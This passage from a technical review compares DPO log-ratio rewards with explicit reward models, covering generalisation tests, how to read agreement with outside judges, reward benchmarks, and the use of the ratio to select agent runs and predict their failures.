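| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After chat training, the explicit reward models averaged 66.5% on the three reworded sets, and the log-ratio rewards averaged 60.2%. On the paraphrases, the explicit model scored higher in all 18 comparisons. But the explicit models already scored higher on the ordinary test answers, and rewording did not lower the log-ratio rewards' scores more. Paraphrasing lowered both by about 7 percentage points, while translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points and the log-ratio rewards' scores by only 3.

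Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test answers are a mild case of rewording, because they are similar in meaning to the training answers but use different words. This is plausible, but it means the chat results cannot distinguish sensitivity to wording from a more general difficulty in learning chat preferences.

The maths results are better evidence. After training on RewardMATH, explicit reward models and log-ratio rewards were equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same collection. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the explicit models were still as accurate, but the log-ratio rewards fell to about chance. Razin and colleagues class the switch to RewardBench as a change of wording within one subject, but the two collections have different solutions, so more than the wording may have changed.

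The log-ratio reward also did far better on these RewardBench pairs after chat training (73.7%) than after maths training (51.5%). The maths-trained reward seems to have learned cues from RewardMATH that work only within that collection.

After chat training, the log-ratio reward averaged 72.0% on maths and code, against 62.1% for the explicit reward model. The advantage came from RewardBench's maths and code pairs, since the two tied on RewardMATH. The log-ratio reward also scored higher on code after maths training. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for these results, and their theory predicts only that the explicit reward model should lose its advantage when the subject changes. If a developer had only chat preferences and needed to rank code, this experiment would favour using the ratio.

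Several checks narrow down the cause of the gap. Razin and colleagues repeated the chat experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with other learning rates and values of β and found the same pattern. They found it again when they trained a log-probability score with no reference policy, so dividing by the reference does not explain the gap. An explicit reward model that averaged the representations at every token of the answer, instead of using only the last one, still behaved like an explicit reward model.

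The most informative variant was a generative verifier, a language model that is given the prompt, the answer and a question such as whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". It averaged 66.6% on the reworded chat answers, and 91.8% on RewardBench maths after training on RewardMATH. The verifier uses the ordinary output layer, so that layer can't be the source of the weakness. The log-ratio reward adds up the probabilities of the answer's own words, whereas the verifier always scores the word "Yes", and the answer affects that score mainly through the model's representation of it.

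A language model trained to give a verdict can therefore judge reworded answers fairly well with its own weights. Like the explicit reward models, the verifiers did worse than the log-ratio reward on maths and code after chat training, averaging 61.6%.

Explicit reward models also separated the two answers in a pair more widely. On ordinary chat pairs, their scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the log-ratio reward. This wider gap is a further advantage if the score is used as a training reward.

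### Checking an answer the model cannot write

A rival explanation for the gap is that the log-ratio reward may be less accurate because its weights also have to learn to produce answers. In many tasks this is harder than checking them, as with a sudoku. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, while a log-ratio reward comes from a policy that also generates them, so raising an answer's score means raising its probability.

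Razin and colleagues proved that a policy's log-ratio reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one even if the policy rarely produces a correct answer. One example is the optimal policy for a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, for any positive δ. Its log-ratio reward scores every correct answer exactly δ above every wrong one, but its total probability of answering correctly is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference policy's. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.2, that factor is about 7.4, so if the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the new policy solves it at most about 7.4 times in a million.

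The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not whether training would produce it. To test that, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of points that visit each point once and travel only along existing links. Checking a proposed trip is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained both scorers from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one valid trip and one invalid ordering of the points.

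On 200 new networks, the log-ratio reward picked the valid trip 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. Yet the policy used to compute that reward generated no valid trips for any training or test network. Razin and colleagues drew only one sample per network, so the policy might occasionally generate a valid trip. Choosing between two orderings is also easier than checking one alone, because the ordering with more real links is usually the valid one.

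Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the difference between checking and writing a much larger role in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They ask why RLHF's two-stage procedure gives better policies than DPO on the same preference pairs. The two-stage procedure adds no information about human preferences, and they prove that both methods end at the same policy under idealised conditions.

The two-stage procedure performed better in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy. An explicit reward model ranked the summaries, and the best and worst formed a new pair for another round of DPO. In a revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. A second pass over the original pairs raised this to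 52.2%, and a round on the newly ranked samples raised it to 59.3% without new human labels.

They argue that this happens because the reward is often a simpler function than the policy that maximises it, and so takes fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. But learning a reward in log-ratio form amounts to learning the policy, because its token scores reflect how each word affects the rest of the answer.

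If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than checking. Swamy and colleagues tested this with summaries of only two words, and the extra round gained about 1 percentage point at most. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Computing ROUGE-L requires the reference summary, which could be copied out as the answer, so writing is about as hard as checking. The extra round gained nothing in this test.

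These experiments mostly concern the quality of the trained policy, which Razin and colleagues accept may be explained by the difficulty of writing. The disagreement is about ranking accuracy. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit reward models fitted held-out summary preferences better than log-ratio rewards did, and they think this, too, is because the log-ratio has to learn something more complex.

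The Hamiltonian test and the theorem on unseen words both count against that explanation, though the test covers one artificial task. Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward and the policy should be equally hard to learn when an answer is a single token. But Razin and colleagues proved that, for single-token answers, the log-ratio reward stays at chance on new words while an explicit reward model can succeed. Complexity may still add to the gap on long, natural answers, where neither group has separated its effect from that of sensitivity to wording. Neither account explains why the log-ratio reward did better on code.

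If a policy can't solve a problem, that alone is no reason to distrust its ranking of solutions, as long as the solutions resemble those in its training data.

### Attempts at a repair

Results from 2026 are mostly consistent with the finding, but they are less controlled. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across different preferences, the log-ratio reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4. Two explicit reward models of similar size, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged 61.9 and 70.0. The models had different training data, so the form of the score is only one possible cause of the gap.

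*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats the weakness as established and also notes that dividing one final result among many tokens gives noisy scores.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, propose a repair for that problem. They argue that the ratio is not "intrinsically unsuitable" and that the fault lies in how developers train it. The usual methods fit only the sum of the token scores over a finished answer. Many different ways of dividing up the sum fit equally well, and some of them reward formatting that happened to accompany success. Gao and colleagues instead train the score at every point in the answer. After t tokens, they take the average log-ratio per token so far,

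v(t) = (β/t) · Σ log(π(token)/π_ref(token))

and train it to predict whether the finished answer will turn out to be correct. This needs no labels for individual steps, only a check of the final answer.

The method was tested with Qwen3-0.6B on ProcessBench, which measures whether a scorer can find the faulty step in a maths solution. The solutions in ProcessBench are in formats that differ from the training data. The method reached an F1 score of 39.1 out of 100, compared with 27.8 for a log-ratio reward trained with DPO and 25.4 for one trained on the correctness of whole answers. The gain was smaller when the score was used to pick the best of several complete answers, with accuracy rising from 26.3% to 28.1%. Better training therefore recovers part of the loss from a change of format, but the method still misses many errors. The experiment did not isolate the effect of changes in vocabulary,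 which the theorem addresses.

Reward models that don't use log-ratios can also be sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies vision-language models that score a robot's progress on a written instruction, and shows that the scores change when someone rephrases the instruction. Averaging the score over five further paraphrases of each instruction made it steadier and more accurate. Penalizing the variance in scores across paraphrases during training did too, and requires no extra queries afterward.

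A developer could try the same with the log-ratio reward by scoring several paraphrases of each answer and averaging the scores. This would reduce random variation between wordings, but it would not correct a consistent reversal like the one in the agreement test, where nearly every paraphrased pair came out in the wrong order. A penalty during training is more promising for that problem, because it would push the policy to raise the probability of "certainly" along with that of "yes".

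## How often the ratio agrees with outside judges

Outside maths and programming, researchers can rarely tell definitively which of two answers is better, so they test the log-ratio reward against an external judge. This judge can be a person, another model or a program that checks answers, as long as it does not share the policy's weights. Researchers usually report the share of answer pairs in which the ratio and the judge prefer the same answer. Published figures range from below 50% to above 95%, and much of that spread depends on where the answers came from and which judge was used.

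### Reading an agreement figure

Suppose two scorers each pick the better answer in 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so they agree in 58%. Keeping only those pairs raises accuracy to 84% (49/58). If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every pair, and accuracy stays at 70%.

| Pairs that both get wrong | Agreement | Accuracy on the agreed pairs |
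|---|---|---|
| 0% (errors never overlap) | 40% | 100% |
| 9% (independent errors) | 58% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 30% (identical errors) | 100% | 70% |

When the accuracy of both scorers is fixed, higher agreement means they share more errors, so their agreement is less useful as a check.

Agreement with even a good judge leaves the ratio's accuracy very uncertain. If a judge is right in 80% of pairs and the ratio agrees with it in 70%, the ratio's accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if the ratio is wrong on every pair the judge gets wrong, and 90% if it is right on all of them. If their errors are independent, the ratio's accuracy is about 83%, slightly higher than the judge's.

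Unreliable labels lower the agreement figure and shrink the measured differences between scorers. If random mistakes leave only 75% of the labels right, a perfect scorer matches 75% of them, and a scorer with a true accuracy of 70% matches 60%. A real difference of 6 percentage points between two scorers shrinks to 3. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some widely used human preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because their labellers disagree with each other.

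A judge that guesses at random agrees with any scorer, good or bad, in half of all pairs.

### The same training data, unfamiliar tests

Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer from the same language models on the same preference pairs, as Razin and colleagues did, and reported the results in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They started from 2- and 7-billion-parameter Gemma models and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained on one of three datasets: HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, where people chose the better answer, or UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. The table averages their results over the three training sets, with three training runs for each.

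| Language model | Same dataset, log-ratio reward | Same dataset, explicit model | Other datasets, log-ratio reward | Other datasets, explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On familiar data, the log-ratio reward and the explicit model did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the log-ratio reward trailed the explicit model by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

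The 90% figure overstates how consistently the explicit model won, apparently because it counts averages over all five unfamiliar datasets. For Gemma 2B, where results for each dataset are available, the explicit model won 11 of 15 comparisons. The log-ratio reward won the other four, two of them by about 1 point after training on Chatbot Arena. The change of data also affected results much more than the choice of scorer did. On unfamiliar datasets, the explicit models lost about 10 points and the log-ratio rewards about 13.

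Two further tests with Gemma 2B changed one thing at a time. In the first, the scorers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles, and the same group of people labeled both sets. In the second, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but two versions of Llama 3 8B wrote the answers and GPT-4 judged them. The log-ratio reward did worse than the explicit model in both tests. Its sensitivity to wording could explain both results, since news summaries use different words from Reddit summaries.

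These experiments date from 2024 and used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Explicit models also did better on chat preferences in the more recent comparisons in the previous section, by Razin and colleagues (2025) and in *RMGAP* (2026).

### Pairs from the policy's own samples

An overseer mostly has to score answers from the policy it oversees, and the datasets above don't include those answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this case with Zephyr-7B-beta, which had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o picked the better answer in each of 500 pairs of the policy's own answers.

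| Scorer | Preference pairs used in training | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio reward | about 60,000 | 69.8% |
| Explicit model, same starting model and dataset | about 60,000 | 62.4% |
| Explicit model from another developer | 555,000 | 65.6% |

This reverses the order that Lin and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the ratio may be less erratic on a policy's own answers, since the policy assigns high probability to their wording. Chen, Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the ratio has an advantage on text from its own policy, while explicit models do better over a wider range of tasks when they have plenty of data. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, because the answers in Lin and colleagues' study did not come from the policy itself.

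A more mundane explanation is how the team chose the pairs. The 500 pairs came from a dataset the team had built for further training. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the team kept the two with the highest and lowest log-ratio rewards, after a penalty for length. The two answers in each pair therefore have very different log-ratio rewards, but an explicit model may score them almost equally.

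A rough calculation suggests how large this effect can be. Suppose that quality and scores are normally distributed, and that two scorers with independent errors each rank 70% of random pairs correctly. If each pair instead consists of the answers that the first scorer rated best and worst out of 16, the first scorer ranks about 95% of pairs correctly and the second about 83%. Selection alone would then put the first scorer 12 percentage points ahead of an equally accurate one. By the same calculation, a scorer that ranks only 70% of its own extreme pairs correctly would rank about 57% of random pairs correctly.

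The real effect was probably smaller, because the length penalty changed which answers the team selected. But the log-ratio reward led the explicit model trained on the same data by only 7.4 points, so selection could account for the whole lead. The sample is also small enough that each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is as large as the lead over the second explicit model. A better test would have people label random pairs of the policy's answers.

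### Two verdicts from one model

A developer can also use a language model as a judge more directly, by prompting it to write a score for an answer. The same weights then produce two scores, the log-ratio reward and the prompted score. If both measured quality well, they would usually agree.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for three rounds on preference pairs labelled with the model's own prompted verdicts. After each round, they compared the verdicts with the log-ratio reward and found that the two did not agree.

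| Round | Disagreement on the pairs it had just trained on | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that preference data of this kind may be unreliable, but the disagreement is not evidence against the log-ratio reward. This model's prompted verdicts were right only about half the time on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better answers. A judge that guesses would disagree with the ratio in 50% of pairs, however accurate the ratio was.

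The figures for the training pairs also suggest that the judge is unreliable. The previous round's model labeled those pairs when prompted to judge them, and the policy's log-ratio reward mostly reproduces those labels because the policy trained on them. The disagreement on these pairs is therefore mainly between the model's current verdicts and its earlier ones, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that contradicts its earlier version half the time has either improved very quickly or is close to guessing, and its RewardBench accuracy suggests that it is guessing.

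On RewardBench, the log-ratio reward was more accurate than the prompted verdicts, and accuracy was higher still on the pairs where the two agreed. A gain like this is expected for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the stronger model in the study. Its prompted verdicts were right about 60% of the time. When a judge with that accuracy agrees with an independent scorer that is right 70% of the time, their shared verdict is right 78% of the time.

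Combining the same scorer with a judge that guesses at random would give no gain, so the weaker model's verdicts must have helped in some other way, perhaps by being slightly better than chance. Zhou and colleagues also left out pairs that the judge scored as ties, so the remaining pairs may have been easier.

They then trained the two scorers to agree. Agreement rose, but it would also have risen if both scorers had learned to make the same mistakes, so it was no longer evidence of accuracy. It took the independent labels in RewardBench to show that accuracy had also improved on the pairs where the scorers agreed.

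### Reward benchmarks

RewardBench was the first public benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and people checked which was better. Often the worse answer has a concrete flaw, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. Lambert and colleagues used it in 2024 to test more than 80 models, including chat models that they scored by the log-ratio reward. The last column of the table covers four older preference datasets, mostly collected from people.

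| Model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Older datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Log-ratio | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Log-ratio | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Log-ratio | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

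Overall, Tulu 2 DPO 70B scored 76.1, compared with 89.0 for ArmoRM, the best explicit model. But on the first four sections, Tulu averaged 79.0, almost the same as RM-Mistral-7B's 79.8. The wide gap between the log-ratio rewards and RM-Mistral-7B is on the older datasets, where the log-ratio rewards were close to chance or below it.

Some explicit models had an advantage there because their developers had trained them on other parts of the same datasets. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Starling-RM-34B, also an explicit model, was not trained on those datasets and still scored 71.4. Lambert and colleagues leave the question open.

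The leaderboard compares finished models, which differ in much more than the form of the score. For example, Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta both used DPO, and their preference data differed only in how the developers filtered UltraFeedback. Alpha scored 74.3 on safety and beta scored 61.0. This 13.3-point difference is about as large as the overall gap between Tulu 2 and ArmoRM.

Some systematic errors also reflect the training data. Zephyr-7B-Gemma's log-ratio reward ranked a refusal above a dangerous answer in only 25% of pairs. UltraRM-13B, an explicit reward model whose training focused on helpfulness, did so in 18%.

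Lin and colleagues removed most of these differences by running their own Gemma 2B scorers on RewardBench. The explicit model averaged 69.4% after training on UltraFeedback and the log-ratio reward 63.8%, compared with 68.5% and 61.6% after training on HH-RLHF. After training on Chatbot Arena, however, the log-ratio reward scored higher, at 60.1% against 56.3%.

In the previous section, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the log-ratio reward did much better than the explicit model on RewardBench's maths and code. Lin and colleagues used a far larger part of the same dataset and got the opposite result, with the log-ratio reward scoring 71.7% and the explicit model 83.0%.

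The amount of training data may explain this. On maths and code, the log-ratio reward scored 12 points higher than the explicit model with the 22,000 conversations in Chatbot Arena, but 5 points lower with the roughly 115,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. The ratio uses an output layer that already predicts code, which could give it an advantage until the explicit model's new output layer has had enough data to learn. This is only a guess, because the two groups also used different language models and the datasets differ in more than size.

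Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ranked answers by the policy's probability alone, without dividing by the reference policy's. Their well-known negative result about DPO is therefore not a result about the ratio, though it is easily mistaken for one. They found that most preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr and Tulu 2 models trained with DPO ranked only 42% correctly. Correcting for answer length raised their accuracy to 54% and 53%.

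The difference between the two scores follows from the DPO loss. Let c be the log of the reference policy's probability for the rejected answer divided by its probability for the preferred one. If the reference policy has the pair in the wrong order, c is positive. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that the policy's probabilities rank the pair correctly only when its loss is at most

−log σ(βc)

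With β at 0.1 and c at 10, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.31. If c is 50, which is quite possible for long answers, the loss has to fall to 0.007. But the log-ratio reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the loss drops below 0.69. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference policy's wrong rankings by the time the model began to overfit. Even on pairs that stayed in the wrong order, the gap in log-ratio rewards had moved in the right direction.

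RewardBench has since become too easy for the best reward models, and a high score on it is a poor guide to usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training. Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2*, a successor with new human-written prompts, and their scores on it correlate strongly with later performance.

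Part of that drop comes from the format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that in most of the 1,865 cases, the scorer has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. If scores follow normal distributions, a scorer that ranks 85% of pairs correctly picks the best of four about 69% of the time. The format could account for 16 of the 20 points, even if the answers were no harder to judge. For the same reason, scores on the new benchmark are not comparable with pairwise figures such as those of Lin and colleagues.

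A newer kind of test measures how stable a scorer is. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed prompts and answers in ten ways that should not affect which answer is better. For instance, they added typing errors or an irrelevant link to the prompt, or they translated the answers, reformatted them or replaced words in them with synonyms. For 26 reward models, they measured how much each change lowered confidence, meaning the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to the better answer.

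On chat pairs, synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, and translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22. Tulu 2 DPO 13B showed no significant loss under any of the ten changes. This is surprising, given how badly log-ratio rewards handled paraphrases in the previous section. It doesn't contradict those results, though, because a scorer with low confidence in the original pairs can't lose much, and one that ranked them at random would pass the audit. The result also comes from a single model. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, another chat model whose scores come from its own output probabilities, lost more confidence than any other model when answers became longer or gained headings and lists.

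### Judges that share the ratio's errors

In several of these tests, the external judge is also a language model. Its errors may overlap with the ratio's, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy.

RewardBench gives limited evidence of such an overlap. Part of its hard chat section comes from LLMBar, a test set designed to mislead model judges. In 92 of these pairs, the worse answer reads well but responds to a slightly different instruction. Tulu 2 DPO 13B, scored by its log-ratio reward, chose the better answer in 25.0% of them, and the explicit reward model Starling-RM-7B did so in 23.9%. Both must therefore have preferred the worse answer in at least 51% of the pairs. On LLMBar's ordinary instructions, they were right in 75% and 80% of pairs, respectively.

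So the same trick can mislead two scorers of different types from different developers. But on another group of adversarial pairs from LLMBar, Tulu was right in 71.6% and Starling in only 31.3%.

Length is another likely source of shared errors, because a small positive term at each token adds up in a long answer. When Chen, Liu and colleagues used the plain log-ratio reward to pick the best and worst of 16 answers, the best was on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst, even though the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, which the policy had trained on, were hardly longer than the rejected ones.

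Model judges also often favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2, a test with GPT-4 as the judge, reports length-corrected results as well. If a ratio and a judge both favoured long answers, they would often agree even if neither measured quality. Length probably does not explain the 69.8% agreement with GPT-4o, though, because the penalty had reduced the average length difference in the dataset to −21 characters.

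A model judge may also prefer text that resembles its own writing, a tendency known as self-preference. If GPT-4 favoured phrasing like its own when it labelled UltraFeedback, DPO on those labels would have made that phrasing more probable, and the log-ratio reward would score it highly. GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer, might then favour the same phrasing, so its agreement with the ratio could come from a shared bias.

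This could inflate the 69.8% figure, but it is less likely to explain the lead over the explicit model trained on the same GPT-4 labels.

Lin and colleagues' breakdown for Gemma 2B allows a partial test of this idea. If shared taste mattered a lot, a ratio trained on GPT-4's labels should do especially well on other datasets that GPT-4 labelled. The table excludes each scorer's own training dataset.

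| Training labels | Log-ratio reward's agreement with GPT-4's labels | Agreement with people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 65.4% | 61.5% |
| People (Chatbot Arena) | 67.9% | 55.4% |
| People (HH-RLHF) | 62.0% | 59.6% |

The ratio agreed more with GPT-4 than with people in every row, including the two where the model was trained only on human labels. GPT-4's labels may be more consistent than those of many different people, or the datasets it labeled may contain easier pairs. There is no sign in these figures that training on GPT-4's labels makes the ratio agree especially well with GPT-4, but a comparison of so few datasets could easily miss such an effect. The choice of test data and judge can move the agreement figure by 12 points, four times the average gap between the log-ratio reward and the explicit model.

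Programs that run code or check a final answer are better judges where they exist, because their verdicts don't depend on length or familiar phrasing. For other tasks, a developer with a small budget for human labels needs to spend some of it on pairs where the ratio and a model judge agree, because all the errors they share are among those pairs. Labels on the pairs where they disagree would show which of the two is more accurate.

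## Using the ratio to choose and steer outputs

A developer can use the log-ratio reward to pick one of several attempts at a task, flag a single attempt, or shift the probabilities of the next token. None of these uses requires further training.

Oh and colleagues tested the first two uses on agents, models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools or talking to a user. They took released models and compared each with an earlier checkpoint. On average, runs chosen by the ratio were better than runs chosen at random. The ratio also predicted failures, though its accuracy varied with the task and with how they combined the token scores.

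### From token scores to a decision

A finished transcript can be scored without generating new text. The developer runs it once through the policy and once through the reference policy, and records the log-probability each assigns to every token the agent wrote. A token's score is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. Tool results and user messages aren't scored, because the agent didn't write them, but they stay in the context for both models.

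The developer then combines the token scores in each step into a step score, and the step scores into a score for the run. The theory supports summing at both stages, but a sum can favour long runs, an effect that averaging removes. Using the lowest step score suits tasks that a single bad step ruins, and using the last step score suits tasks where the final action decides the outcome. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations of such rules.

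Their formula for the highest or lowest token score has a catch. It finds the extreme probability under each model separately and only then compares the two. Suppose a step has three tokens:

| Token | Policy | Reference policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.05 | +2.30 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.69 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The lowest log-ratio is −0.69, but the formula returns +0.69 because it compares the policy's 0.1 for the second token with the reference's 0.05 for the first. For the highest score, it returns 0 instead of +2.30. The result therefore doesn't describe any single token. The paper's discussion refers to the maximum token advantage, which is a different quantity.

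### Good choices and good luck

When tools or users bring chance into a task, an optimal policy's log-ratio still gives the advantage of each action but no longer adds up to the total reward. The formula that Oh and colleagues derive for the reward of a single action shows why:

r(s,a) = β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V*(s) − E[V*(s′)]

The last term is the average value of the states that could follow. The run continues from only one of them, and its value usually differs from the average by an amount that neither model's probabilities show. The values therefore no longer cancel as they do in plain text.

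For example, an agent can search a catalogue, which finds the right item 80% of the time, or guess, which is right 20% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, β is 1, and the reference policy picks each action half the time. The optimal policy searches 65% of the time, so its log ratio to the reference policy is +0.26 for searching and −0.34 for guessing. An agent that searches and finds nothing therefore scores higher than one that guesses correctly, which is the right order for judging the agent's decision but not for choosing which result to give the customer.

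### Picking one run out of eight

Oh and colleagues sampled eight runs per task and kept the one with the highest score. They used four benchmarks: BFCLv4, where tool calls must match a reference; WebShop, a simulated online shop; AgentDojo, which has office, banking and travel tasks; and the airline part of τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. In the table of success rates, greedy decoding is a single run in which the model always takes the most probable token, and a perfect pick succeeds whenever any of the eight runs does.

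| Benchmark (tasks) | Model | Average sample | Greedy decoding | Log-ratio pick | Perfect pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 (200) | Gemma4-4B | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| BFCLv4 (200) | Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| WebShop (100) | Gemma4-4B | 41.6% | 32.0% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| WebShop (100) | Qwen3.5-9B | 26.4% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| AgentDojo (97) | Gemma4-4B | 38.8% | 48.5% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
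| AgentDojo (97) | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| Airline (50) | Gemma4-4B | 34.5% | 34.0% | 48.0% | 58.0% |
| Airline (50) | Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| Average | Gemma4-4B | 33.1% | 33.4% | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| Average | Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 54.6% | 62.1% | 67.5% |

On average, choosing outputs by the ratio closed about half of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one. But it tied with greedy decoding on BFCLv4 and did worse than it on AgentDojo. There, greedy decoding matched the perfect pick and used one run instead of eight. The gains came from WebShop and the airline tasks, where varied attempts helped.

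The best of the trained reward models in the comparison, ThinkPRM-14B, averaged 33.6% and 54.9%, hardly better than random. It had been trained on maths solutions, which are very different from these tasks. AgentPRM was a tougher comparison because the team trained it on WebShop itself. On runs from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average sample succeeded 31% of the time, AgentPRM's picks 33% and the ratio's picks 35%. The last two figures differ by two tasks out of 100.

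Scores based only on the policy's confidence worked badly for selecting runs. The Gemma4-4B runs selected using one such score, Self-Certainty, succeeded 29.0% of the time, less often than the average sample. Using such scores as training rewards causes other problems.

### Predicting failure

To work as an alarm, the score must separate successes from failures across different tasks. Oh and colleagues tested this with one greedy run on each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read each transcript and predict the outcome.

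| Model running the task | Airline, log-ratio | Airline, Sonnet 4.6 | Retail, log-ratio | Retail, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

The ratio led for three models and nearly tied for the fourth on the airline tasks, but it clearly trailed Sonnet for three models on the retail tasks. Retail tasks often end in one decisive tool call, such as an exchange or a change to an order, and a judge that reads the transcript can compare that call with the customer's request. Airline tasks are mostly long negotiations about what the rules allow.

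The airline lead is based on few cases. Qwen3-14B solved only 12% of those tasks (six runs), and the 95% interval for its log-ratio score is 0.44 to 0.96. The ratio's interval overlaps Sonnet's for every model, and Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

An alarm also has to come early enough to act on. In the airline runs, the scores of successes and failures separated from the start. This would allow an early warning, but it also suggests that the score partly reflects how hard the task is, which an advantage should not measure. In the retail runs, the scores of the two groups stayed close until the end, when the agent may already have changed the order.

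A likelihood ratio from one model family can score the work of another. When Gemma4-4B and its base model scored the airline runs of the two Qwen models, AUROC was 0.754 and 0.727, about the same as when the Qwen models scored their own runs. A developer could therefore use a ratio from another model family as an external judge, which is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

Oh and colleagues tried to find the error in each of 184 failed runs by teams of agents by picking the step with the lowest score. On the runs from a hand-built agent system, this was about as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained for the task.

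### How much the aggregation rule contributes

The success rates and AUROC figures above use whichever of the 25 combinations worked best in each setting, and choosing by test results inflates the scores. If 25 worthless combinations gave independent results on the airline tasks, the best of them would average an AUROC of about 0.67 for Gemma4-4B and about 0.75 for Qwen3-14B, which is higher because Qwen3-14B had only six successes. The real combinations overlap a lot, so the inflation is smaller. Still, the ratio's 0.739 for Qwen3-14B is weak evidence, while its 0.865 for Gemma4-4B is too high for this effect to explain.

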